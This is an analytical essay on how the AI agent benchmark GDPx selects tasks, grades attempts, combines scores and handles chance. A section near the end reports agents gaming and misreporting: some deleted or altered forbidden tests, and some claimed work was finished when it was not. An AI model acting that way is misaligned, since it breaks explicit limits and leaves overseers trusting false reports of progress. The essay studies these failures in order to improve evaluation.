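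The most serious one concerns faulty tasks. Suppose a share *b* of the candidate tasks is broken in a way that makes them impossible, and a share *h* of the sound ones is hard enough to keep. Every broken task survives the selection, because every model fails it. Among the tasks that remain, the broken share is

*b* / ( *b* + (1 − *b*)*h* )

If an author makes a serious mistake in 5% of the candidate tasks, and 10% of the sound ones are hard enough, broken tasks make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%, of the benchmark.

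The problem gets worse as models improve. If better models leave only 2% of the sound candidates hard enough, the broken share rises to 72%. Reviewers who catch four out of five broken tasks would cut the share from 34% to about 10% in the first case, but only from 72% to 34% in the second. These numbers are invented, but the trend doesn't depend on them. I think the formula is also the best argument for Kan and colleagues' claim that outside expertise has become necessary, because a level of care that was good enough when models failed most sound tasks is no longer good enough now that they fail so few.

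Humanity's Last Exam fits the pattern. Its organisers first tested the questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, which would have removed many good questions but very few with wrong answer keys.

Selecting for difficulty tends to remove tasks whose graders are too loose, because those tasks look easy. The faults that remain are mostly those that push scores down, such as missing files, misleading instructions and narrow graders. A benchmark made this way is therefore more likely to understate what models can do than to overstate it, and the highest achievable score may be well below 100%. If a tenth of the tasks in GDPx were impossible, only about 71 of the 81 points of headroom left in late November would be achievable.

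In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, a safety classifier can have the same effect as a broken task. If a benchmark's makers count a blocked attempt as a failure, an easy task that triggers the classifiers looks hard and stays in the benchmark. A model with weaker classifiers would solve it without being any more capable.

Later results offer some reassurance, because a model's success on a task is good evidence that the task is solvable. November's seven-point rise in the top score would be hard to explain if most of the tasks that earlier models failed were impossible. The rise is much weaker evidence about the finance and law tasks, since the overall average could rise without any successes in those fields.

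### Low scores by design

Low scores at launch are also partly a result of choosing tasks that models fail. If the makers keep only tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, those models will score below 20% or a little above it. Opus 5.5's 12.0% is about what such a rule would produce. The score confirms that SemiAnalysis and its partners found 206 tasks of the difficulty they wanted, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show how much professional work AI can do.

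Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark makers often set difficulty relative to what earlier AI could do, not relative to human performance. Requiring a solve rate under 20% also defines difficulty relative to AI. A task that takes a specialist a week could meet that requirement, but so could one that a trainee finishes in a morning, if it happens to hit a weakness of current models.

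Hong and colleagues instead took 11 pieces of work that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and gave them to six models. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria, though Hong and colleagues still concluded that AI could not yet automate their jobs. At launch, the same two models scored 8.5% and 9.6% on GDPx. The fields and the grading also differ, so task selection can't explain the whole gap, but the comparison shows how much a score depends on whether the tasks were picked from people's regular work or for being ones that models fail.

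This is hard to reconcile with the reason Kan and colleagues gave in November for working with partners, which was to make the tasks "truly representative of their respective domains". Tasks can be representative in form, with the documents, software and deliverables that professionals use, but their difficulty can't be representative if the makers leave out whatever the best models do well.

### Which models the selection can hurt

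The models used to select the tasks can also end up at a disadvantage. For example, suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 50% of 300 candidate tasks. Both solve the same 100 tasks, each solves another 50 that the other fails, and neither solves the remaining 100. If the makers keep only the 150 tasks that A fails, A scores 0% on the resulting benchmark and B scores 33%. If they also drop the tasks that B solves, both score 0%, and a third model that is no better overall could beat them both because it has different strengths.

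Chance weakens this effect. A model that solves a task one time in five has a 51% probability of failing it three times in a row, so many tasks that the model can sometimes solve will survive a filter that keeps only those it fails three times. If the candidates were 100 tasks that the model solves one time in five and 100 that it solves half the time, about 64 would survive. On a fresh run, the model would solve about 26% of those, despite having failed each one three times. Makers who compared the two results might mistake this change in luck for an improvement in the model, so the attempts used to select tasks should never count towards its published score.

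Kan and colleagues name GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 when they explain how hard a task now has to be. If those two models were also used to select the tasks, both were handicapped at launch, though Opus 5.5 still came first and Astra third. Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon, 12.0% to 10.9%, would understate its real advantage. Carbon's lead over Astra might be partly an artefact of the selection, though safety classifiers also lowered Astra's score. With gaps this small, a modest handicap could change the order.

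GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after GDPx, so the tasks can't have been chosen specifically to defeat them. Some of their gain over older models could therefore come from not having that handicap rather than from greater ability. But Kan and colleagues observed at launch that models from the same family sometimes have very similar strengths and weaknesses across the domains. If so, a new model would share part of its predecessor's disadvantage. Newer models also don't always score higher. Gemini 4 Neon, which also came out after GDPx, scored only 10.1%, slightly below Carbon, an older model from the same family.

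Benchmark makers can reduce the problem by testing candidate tasks on models from several developers, so that the selection doesn't lower the scores of only one model family. They can also record how often each model failed the sound candidates before any were selected, which would show how unusual the selected tasks are. The choice of test models matters more for a second version, and SemiAnalysis was already recruiting for GDPx v2 in November. If it replaces the tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra now solves with new ones that Astra fails, Astra will lose points because it was the leading model when the tasks were chosen.

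## Grading a single attempt

For each attempt, the grader decides what the agent got right, and a rule then converts those verdicts into a numerical grade.

Whether GDPx uses binary or partial grading depends on the domain. Law and finance default to binary grading, so at least some of the other nine domains presumably start from partial grades, though the two rules give the same grade on a task with a single pass-or-fail check. Kan and colleagues could switch law and finance to partial grading only because the graders there record more than a final pass or fail, which suggests a rubric or something similar. Datacurve and LatchBio, by contrast, grade their own benchmarks with programs. GDPx therefore very likely mixes several kinds of grader with different weaknesses.

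### Tests run on the finished work

Automated grading works best on software tasks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the usual procedure in SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in public code. The agent gets a bug report, for example that a date function fails when the dates include a time zone, and the benchmark runs the project's own tests on the agent's fix.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, uses two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass after the agent's changes. The "pass-to-pass" tests already passed and must still pass. An attempt has to pass both sets, with no partial credit, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*. The second set catches damage that a human reader could easily miss, such as a calendar broken by a fix to the date function.

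The same idea works outside code. Terminal-Bench checks whether files exist, services respond and commands succeed. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office workflows listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, checks the final state of the company's databases. For the loan task, a program could change the sales figures in the agent's spreadsheet and check whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, the agent typed in numbers where it should have written formulas.

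Tests check only what they exercise, so code can pass all of them and still be insecure or too tangled to maintain. A good solution can also fail if a test calls a function by a name that the instructions never mention.

### A measured quantity

Some work produces a result that a program can measure, such as the return of a trading strategy or the speed of a circuit. The measurement then needs a scale. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, reports for its optimisation tasks how much of the remaining gap to a target the agent closed. If the starting value is *b*, the target is *t* and the agent reaches *m*, that share is

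(*m* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

If a hypothetical circuit takes 2.0 nanoseconds per operation and the target is 1.5, an agent that reduces the time to 1.9 has closed a fifth of the gap and earns 0.2. In AgentSWE, no agent closed more than 5% of the gap on average. A binary version would need a pass mark, and the grade would depend heavily on where the author set it.

This kind of grader needs no reference answer, and it can reward a solution better than any the task's author thought of. But its score reflects only the quantity it measures. A fast circuit can still give wrong outputs, so the grader has to check that the circuit works before timing it.

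Trading results also depend on luck. A strategy chosen without skill, whose yearly returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 16%, will still gain more than 16% in about one year out of six, and a grader that looks at a single year will reward it. An agent can also tune its strategy to fit the data it has been given, so the grader should use data the agent has never seen. AgentSWE does this with held-out cases, and it found that agents often produced work that fitted the visible cases but did poorly on the rest.

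### A rubric read by a model

A legal memo can't be tested by running it, so a judge has to read it. The judge is usually another language model. It receives the agent's memo, the rubric and often the source documents, and decides whether the memo meets each criterion. Software then combines the verdicts.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a strict form of rubric grading for 120 legal tasks, developed with the legal AI company Harvey. Three judges assess each piece of work, and its grade is the fraction of judges who passed it on every criterion. If two judges do and the third does not, the grade is 0.67. If the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact that matters to the result, the grade is 0 regardless of how it did on the rubric.

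That last rule makes up for a weakness of rubrics, which cover only what their writers thought to include. For example, a memo can identify the right clause, reach the right conclusion and stay within the page limit, but still cite a court case that never happened. Few rubric writers would think to add a criterion against citing that particular case.

The judge can also be wrong about a criterion that is in the rubric. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) introduces PACE-Bench, which has 43 software requests and 750 acceptance conditions, or about 17 per request. Its automatic evaluator agrees with a consensus of independent experts 95.2% of the time. That is good enough for partial grading, where one error moves the grade by a few hundredths, but errors matter much more in binary grading. If a judge had a 4.8% chance of wrongly rejecting each condition, independently of the others,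 an attempt that met all 17 conditions would pass only 43% of the time.

Taking the majority verdict of three such judges on each condition would raise this to about 89% if their mistakes were independent. Language models often share blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller. But real errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous conditions, which makes the problem milder than 43% suggests.

Human experts can notice faults that a rubric doesn't cover, and OpenAI's GDPval relies mainly on them to compare pieces of work. But experts are slow and expensive, and a benchmark that tests every new model requires many grades.

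### The arithmetic of twenty criteria

Suppose a rubric has twenty criteria, and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Under partial grading, its attempts average 0.95. Under binary grading it has to meet all twenty, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Other levels of skill give these results:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average partial grade | Binary pass rate |
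|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 82% |

Binary grading widens the gaps between strong agents and narrows those between weak ones. Between the 80% agent and the 99% agent, the partial grade rises by 19 points and the pass rate by about 81. But the pass rate barely separates the 60% agent from the 80% agent. With one attempt at each of 19 tasks, roughly the number each GDPx domain would get in an even split, the 80% agent would still have an 80% chance of passing none. Partial grades would separate the two easily. Switching to partial grading in law and finance is therefore sensible, since the near-zero binary scores there could hide large differences between models.

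Real criteria aren't independent. An agent with an average of 0.95 might miss one criterion in every attempt and never pass. Another with the same average might do nineteen attempts perfectly and produce nothing in the twentieth, for a pass rate of 95%. Neither score determines the other, so a benchmark has to report both. Stripe Evals, which tests coding agents on payment software, does this. According to *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026), the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

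### Many tests passed, few assignments finished

The gap was wider still in a simulated software company. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested each of eleven models on 101 development assignments, every one in a different real code project. The agent joins a company of 26 simulated colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the customer wants. It starts with a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and records, resolve contradictions between them and write the code. Private tests then grade the result.

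KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) adds some details of scale. The agent has eight hours, the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, and a typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. These were the best results:

| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
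| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The first two models swap places depending on the grading rule, but a difference of one assignment could easily be due to chance. If the result of each test were independent, an agent that passed 63% of tests would complete about 8% of assignments with only five or six tests each. Assignments this large almost certainly have more tests, so the passes must be clustered, with agents doing well throughout some assignments and badly throughout others.

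The two rules gave clearly different results in one of the paper's experiments. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so the models no longer had to get them from colleagues. Both then passed about 16 percentage points more tests, but neither completed any more assignments. The improvement would not have helped a customer waiting for finished software, but a researcher who looked only at completed assignments would have wrongly concluded that clear requirements make no difference.

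The 63% probably overstates how much work the agent saves a person, because agents' reports on their own work don't reliably show what is left to do. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A person taking over would have to find these failures as well as work through the gaps the agent admitted.

These results may not fully carry over to a real office, because a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues, and real colleagues might explain things better or worse. The figures on false reports come from Opus 5.5 alone.

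### When only complete work counts

Some work has no value until all of it is done. Each task in *CrossSWE* (2026) spans two or more code projects, and changing only one of them is insufficient. If one program starts sending data in a new format that the receiving program can't read, the unfinished change may be worse than no change at all, and partial credit for it would be misleading.

All-or-nothing grading also makes sense when one bad action can outweigh a day of good ones. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a benchmark of 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. The agent solves a day only if it completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action. Under partial grading, an agent that paid 49 invoices correctly and sent the fiftieth payment to a fraudster might score 0.98.

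ORGWorld also shows that strict grading doesn't have to produce very low scores. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, though 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. So binary grading alone doesn't explain the near-zero results in GDPx's law and finance tasks.

Both rules can give poor grades on the earlier loan task. The agent that skipped the amendment gets the limit, the quarter and the repayment wrong, and tells a company about to breach its loan agreement that nothing is wrong. If it meets the other five criteria, partial grading still gives it 0.63. Binary grading gives 0 to an agent whose only mistake is a memo that runs three lines onto a second page.

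A better rule for this task would give an attempt no credit unless it meets the criteria for the limit, the quarter and the repayment, and would then give partial credit for the remaining criteria. Artificial Analysis's rule on hallucinations sets the same kind of condition. But someone has to decide which criteria are essential, and that takes the same expertise as writing the task.

Partial grading is better when the parts of a job are useful separately. If a lawyer asks for summaries of ten contracts and one is poor, the other nine still save time. Partial grading also suits research on improving agents, as the experiment with complete requirements illustrates.

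A middle way is to apply the all-or-nothing rule to smaller units. *SWE-Recreation* (Xu and Yu, 2026) asked agents to explore 54 real websites and Android apps and then rebuild them without seeing the original code. The apps have 1,446 hidden requirements, about 27 each, and many describe a workflow of several steps. The best systems reached 0.530 on a weighted measure of fidelity and fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. If a pass had required the whole app, scores would probably have been close to zero. Requiring whole workflows still ties each piece of credit to something a user could do.

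### Correct work rejected, faulty work accepted

All of this assumes the grader's verdicts are right. A grader can reject correct work (a false negative) or accept faulty work (a false positive). When Datacurve introduced DeepSWE, it measured both errors for SWE-Bench Pro and reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives.

For the audit, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of the two benchmarks and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged independently whether each attempt had solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its verdicts with the graders'. VentureBeat gives slightly different figures for SWE-Bench Pro, with 8.5% of wrong solutions accepted and 24% of correct ones rejected. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

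Datacurve's exact rates deserve some caution because it was comparing a rival's benchmark with its own, and because its judge is a model that can make mistakes. But a high rate of wrong rejections is easy to believe, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents defects in the rival's benchmark.

Such errors distort scores in a way that depends on how good the agent is. If an agent truly solves a share *q* of the tasks, VentureBeat's figures imply a measured score of

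0.76*q* + 0.085(1 − *q*)

An agent that solves 80% of the tasks scores about 62%. One that solves 10% scores about 15%, and half of its passes are false. False passes and false failures cancel out when an agent's true solve rate is about 26%. The benchmark understates agents above that rate and overstates those below it. As a result, the measured gap between any two agents is about a third smaller than the true gap.

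False positives therefore matter most on very hard benchmarks, where nearly all the work that reaches the grader is faulty. If a model solves 10% of tasks and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of its failures, its score rises by 1.8 points. Only 1.1 points separated the first and second models on GDPx at launch. The 2% figure is illustrative, and GDPx's actual error rate could be much lower, especially if its makers kept only tasks that models mostly fail. If the rate were the same for every model, it would also raise all their scores by nearly the same amount, so it would distort the scores more than the ranking.

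*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of each kind of error. In one project, the programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the earlier tests. Those tests require the check to return "false" for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain it, so an agent that writes the check correctly fails. In another task, the programmers had adjusted existing tests to fit a change in the code but added no new ones, so the grader has little to check.

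Benchmark makers can catch many of these faults by testing the grader itself. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a procedure for software built in stages. One author writes the tests from a specification, and another writes a reference solution from the same specification. The new tests must fail on the previous stage of the software and pass on the new one. Human reviewers then run every stage and check that the tests enforce the behavior a user would see.

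Requiring new tests to fail first would have exposed tests that check nothing new. Having two authors helps with the opposite fault, because if the tests depend on a name or quirk that the specification doesn't mention, the second author probably won't guess it and the reference solution will fail. The makers could also look for false positives by giving the grader deliberately wrong work, such as a loan memo written without the amendment.

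### Passing without doing the job

An agent can also exploit a weak grader. KIberblick reports that in SWE-CoWork, agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests. A programmer may have a harmless reason to do this, such as an outdated test. But removing a failing test is also a quick way to make a project look healthy, and a grader that runs whatever tests it finds in the folder would reward it.

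AgentSWE found a version of this that looked less deliberate. Some agents delivered software that looked complete but didn't work, and said they had finished things when their own records showed otherwise. A model judge that reads the code and the closing report could easily accept those claims. Running the software on unseen cases is a much better check.

The general defence is to prevent the agent from accessing the grader. Tests should be private and run from a clean copy after the attempt has ended, and the grader should check the outcome before reading the agent's account of it. People should also read a sample of the attempts that passed, because these include any in which the agent found a way to pass without doing the work. Benchmark makers tend to study only the failures, when a score seems too low.

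## Combining the grades into one score

A model that attempts each of the 206 tasks three times ends up with 618 grades, and the GDPx ranking turns them into one number. The tasks come in groups, since each belongs to a data partner and each partner to a domain. The natural way to combine the grades is to work upwards through those groups and take a plain average at each level:

1. Average the grades of the three attempts at a task.
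2. Average the tasks of each partner.
3. Average the partners within each domain.
4. Average the eleven domains.

In symbols, with *g* for the grade of an attempt, *T* for a task, *P* for a partner and *D* for a domain:

*T* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃) / 3

*P* = (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) / *n*

*D* = (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₘ) / *m*

GDPx = 100 × (*D*₁ + … + *D*₁₁) / 11

Here *n* is the number of tasks a partner made, and *m* is the number of partners, which is three in chip design, two in materials science and one everywhere else. The calculations below assume that GDPx follows this rule, with three attempts at every task. The shares given earlier for financial work and for work on computers and AI also assume that GDPx follows the rule's last step.

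The main alternative to the four-step rule is a plain average over all 206 tasks. The published scores don't fit such an average if every grade is 0 or 1. A model with 67 successes in 618 attempts would score 10.8%, and one with 68 would score 11.0%, so no model could score 10.9%, the launch score that Kan and colleagues list for Gemini 4 Carbon. Eight of the thirteen launch scores in their list are impossible for the same reason. GDPx must therefore weight tasks unequally, give partial grades on some of them or leave some attempts out. This is consistent with the four-step rule but doesn't prove it.

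### What one task is worth

Each domain contributes up to 9.1 points to a perfect score of 100. A domain's only partner controls all 9.1, while each of the three chip-design partners controls 3.0. The weight of a single task also depends on how many tasks its partner made:

| Partner | Partner's weight | One task out of 10 | One task out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only partner in its domain | 9.1 points | 0.91 | 0.30 |
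| One of two (materials science) | 4.5 points | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| One of three (chip design) | 3.0 points | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In a plain average over 206 tasks, each task would be worth 0.49 points. Under the four-step rule, a biology task from a set of ten would count nine times as much as a chip-design task from a set of thirty.

Averaging by partner can change a domain's score a lot. Suppose the three chip-design partners made 5, 10 and 25 tasks, and a model solves 2, 1 and 0 of them, respectively. The partner scores are 40%, 10% and 0%, so the domain score is 16.7%. If all 40 tasks were pooled, it would be 7.5%. The difference adds 0.8 points to the model's overall score, compared with a gap of 1.1 points between first and second place at launch.

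This weighting is defensible because a partner shouldn't get to define chip design just by delivering the most tasks, and three companies' views of the field are probably better than one. But tasks in the smallest set carry the most weight each, so a mistake in one of those five would affect the score more than a mistake in one of the 25.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Equal weighting by domain is a common choice. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a combined score for language models, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. But there are other reasonable choices, and they can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models in three domains:

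| Domain | Tasks | Share of market | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 10 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Law | 10 | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Materials science | 40 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| **Average by domain** | | | **23.3%** | **18.3%** |
| **Average by task** | | | **16.7%** | **21.7%** |
| **Average by market size** | | | **18.0%** | **23.5%** |

Model A wins if domains count equally, because of its one very good result, in law. Model B wins if tasks count equally, because materials science has the most tasks, and also if domains are weighted by market size, because software has the most customers. None of these averages is the correct one, and a law firm should ignore all three and buy Model A for its result in law.

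Equal weights are cruder than weights based on market size, but they leave less room for dispute. Weighting by market size would fit the revenue argument SemiAnalysis used to choose the domains, but it would require a revenue forecast for each field, and the score would change whenever someone revised a forecast.

The domains don't have equal influence on the ranking, though. Each domain contributes one eleventh of the difference between two models' scores in it to the gap between their overall scores. If one model beats another by 30 points in RSI, it gains 2.7 points on that model overall. If the best and worst models in materials science are only two points apart, that domain can shift the gap between any two models by at most 0.2 points. A domain where every model scores 0 has no effect on the order.

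Finance and law were close to that extreme at launch. A model with zeros in both can't score above 81.8%, and one that scored 12.0% overall must have averaged 14.7% in the other nine domains. A model that solved a quarter of the finance tasks while its rivals stayed at zero would gain 2.3 points on them overall from that domain alone.

The second ranking that Kan and colleagues published in November changes the domain weights. It drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so each of the remaining eight domains is worth 12.5 points if they still count equally. Law and finance, which now receive partial grades, together go from 18% of the weight to 25%. A model's scores in the two rankings are therefore on different scales, and a higher score in the second doesn't mean it did better work.

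### Three attempts at each task

A task that a model solves once in three attempts has an average grade of 0.33. It would count as 1 under "solved at least once" and as 0 under "solved every time".

Which of these is most useful depends on what happens to the work. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent three times and keep the version that passes, so "at least once" roughly describes the programmer's results. Someone who sends out the agent's legal memos without reading them needs "every time". The average gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is a sensible default when the benchmark's makers don't know who will use the agent or how.

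The average can't distinguish a reliable agent from an erratic one. Take a steady agent that always solves the same 12% of tasks and always fails the rest, and an erratic agent that has a 12% chance on every attempt at every task:

| Agent | Average | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Erratic | 12% | 32% | 0.2% |

Real agents fall between the two. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a model that has solved a task once is more likely than usual to solve it again, but luck can still play a large part in long tasks.

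### How far chance can move a score

Luck can affect a 12% score in two ways, by different amounts. The same model could get different grades if it attempted the same tasks again. The partners could also have written 206 different tasks of the same type, and some models would have scored higher on those.

The simplest estimate that covers both kinds treats the score as a plain average of 206 binary tasks, drawn independently from a large supply of similar ones. If *p* is the score, *n* is the number of tasks and *r* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, then the standard error is

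√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + 2*r*)/3 )

The steady agent's three attempts always agree, so the second and third add no information. Its *r* is 1 and its standard error is 2.3 points. The erratic agent's *r* is 0 and its standard error is 1.3 points. An *r* of 0.5 gives a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% range, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, runs from 7.6% to 16.4% for the steady agent and from 9.4% to 14.6% for the erratic one.

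The order reverses if we consider only a second run of the same tasks. The steady agent would get exactly 12% again, while the erratic agent's score would still have a standard error of 1.3 points. Getting nearly the same score on a repeat run is good evidence that the model is consistent, but very little evidence that it would get that score on 206 other tasks.

This is also why extra attempts soon add little. With *r* at 0.5, going from three attempts per task to ten reduces the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.7 points and takes 2,060 attempts. Doubling the number of tasks, with three attempts each, reduces it to 1.3 points and takes 1,236 attempts. At $20 per attempt, that saves about $16,000 per model in running costs compared with ten attempts per task. But it requires writing another 206 expert tasks, which is surely the expensive part.

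Three of the simplifications matter:

- **Equal task weights.** If five domains had 10 tasks each and six had 26, counting the domains equally would be as noisy as a plain average of only 166 tasks. The steady agent's standard error would rise from 2.3 to 2.5 points.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Partners may build several tasks from one data set or one company's files, and a model that misreads the files could fail all of them. If the tasks came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error would be 3.4 points.
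- **Binary grades.** Partial grades usually vary less from task to task, which makes the average more precise.

Partial grading can make a score much more precise than pass-or-fail grading. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents can choose the next experiment in a biology laboratory. The benchmark has 20 tasks, each with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, and each agent attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%, or about seven points either side. If each task had been graded pass or fail, a score of 41% would have had a margin of about 22 points. Some GDPx domains may therefore be measured more precisely than the binary formula implies.

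None of these ranges accounts for faulty tasks, wrong verdicts by graders or a filter that happened to disadvantage one model. More attempts wouldn't reduce those errors.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.1 points at launch. If their results were statistically unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be 3.1 points for two steady agents and 1.8 for two erratic ones. The lead is smaller than either, so the totals alone give almost no reason to think that Opus is the better agent. The same calculation for some later comparisons gives a mixed picture:

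| Comparison | Gap | Gap needed, steady agents | Gap needed, erratic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The rise in the top score during November holds up even under the harsher assumption, but Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 doesn't hold up under either assumption. Kan and colleagues describe both models as "decisively above" all others in raw intelligence. The main ranking supports placing Fable decisively above Carbon only if chance differences between runs explain much of the variation, or if Fable leads consistently on individual tasks.

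Other benchmark makers publish margins of error that help readers judge such gaps. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include a test of agents on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads it with 75.5% ± 4.7 and Opus 5.5 follows with 73.5% ± 4.9, so the order of those two is uncertain. The top two scores on LabBench are even closer, with Astra at 40.8% and Opus 5.5 at 40.5%, and Reilly and colleagues call it a tie.

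However, overlapping intervals don't always mean a tie. In LabBench, Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, with an interval from 23% to 37%, which overlaps with Astra's. Astra scored 11.2 points higher, which is more than the threshold of about 9.9 points that comes from combining the two margins. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, which would have had to raise Astra's score and lower Grok's by a lot at the same time.

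Even that method wastes information, because it treats the models as if they had been graded on different tasks. If the shared set happens to contain many easy tasks, every model benefits, and most of that luck cancels out in a comparison. Comparing two models task by task, and looking only at the tasks where their results differ, takes advantage of this.

Here is the calculation for one attempt at each task. Model A solves 25 of the 206 tasks and Model B solves 23, a gap of about one point. If *a* is the number of tasks only A solves and *b* is the number only B solves, the standard error of the gap is roughly

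√(*a* + *b*) / 206

If the two models' results were unrelated, they would share about three successes by chance. A alone would then succeed on 22 tasks and B alone on 20, and the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points. If they shared 20 successes instead, with the same totals, A alone would succeed on five tasks and B alone on three, and the standard error would fall to 1.4 points.

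Even if A solves everything B solves plus two more tasks, that is weak evidence that A is better, since two tosses of a fair coin land the same way half the time. A would need at least six such tasks, with none going the other way, before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the models were equally good, six tasks would all favor the same model only one time in 32. Six tasks are 2.9 points of the score, so with one attempt per task no smaller lead could pass this test.

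Three attempts at each task can reveal smaller differences. If A succeeded one more time than B on each of six tasks and they tied on the rest, A's overall lead would be only one point but would still pass. A lead the size of Opus's over Carbon could therefore be real. The two totals aren't enough to tell whether it is, but the results on each task might be.

How much the pairing helps depends on how alike the models are. Kan and colleagues report that, at launch, Opus 5.5 won in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, while Carbon won in biology and software engineering. Models with such different strengths probably succeed on fewer of the same tasks, so comparing them task by task may not narrow the uncertainty much. It should work better for two models from the same family, whose strengths are sometimes very similar.

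A ranking also puts one model first even if all of them are equally good. If five models, each with a true success rate of 12% and *r* at 0.5, ran the same 206 tasks, the top scorer would finish about 0.6 points ahead of the second on average, and a new run would often put a different model first. The launch ranking has 20 models, so some adjacent ones are probably in the wrong order.

Domain scores are much less certain than the total. In a domain of 19 tasks, solving one more task every time adds 5.3 points to a model's domain score, and a score of 30% has a standard error of 6 to 11 points. A narrow lead in one domain is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better there, though a lead of 30 points probably reflects a real difference.

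Scores of zero need separate treatment because the formula gives them a standard error of 0, as if they were certain. For a model that fails all 19 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate at similar work is about 15% if its three attempts at each task always have the same result, or about 5% if the attempts are independent.

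## Scores, costs and the effect of safety blocks

Kan and colleagues tested 20 models for the launch of GDPx, and their website lists these 13 in its comparison of domains:

| Model | Developer | Score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5% |
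| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 3.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7% |

Given the margins of error, most neighbouring models in this list could easily swap places, but the top and bottom clearly differ. Opus scored more than four times as high as GLM 5.3.

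The ranking of 26 November, still the latest in early December, has two new leaders: GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Carbon dropped to fifth with an unchanged 10.9%, and Gemini 4 Neon came sixth with 10.1%. Kan and colleagues describe Carbon as the best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, so models from those two companies must also hold third and fourth place. One is presumably Opus 5.5, and the other may be GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released with Astra.

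Both leaders roughly doubled their predecessors' scores, Astra from 9.6% and Fable from 8.5%, but that doesn't make them twice as capable. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an index where the leading models score around 60. If many GDPx tasks were only slightly too hard for the models of early November, a modest improvement would be enough to solve a lot of them.

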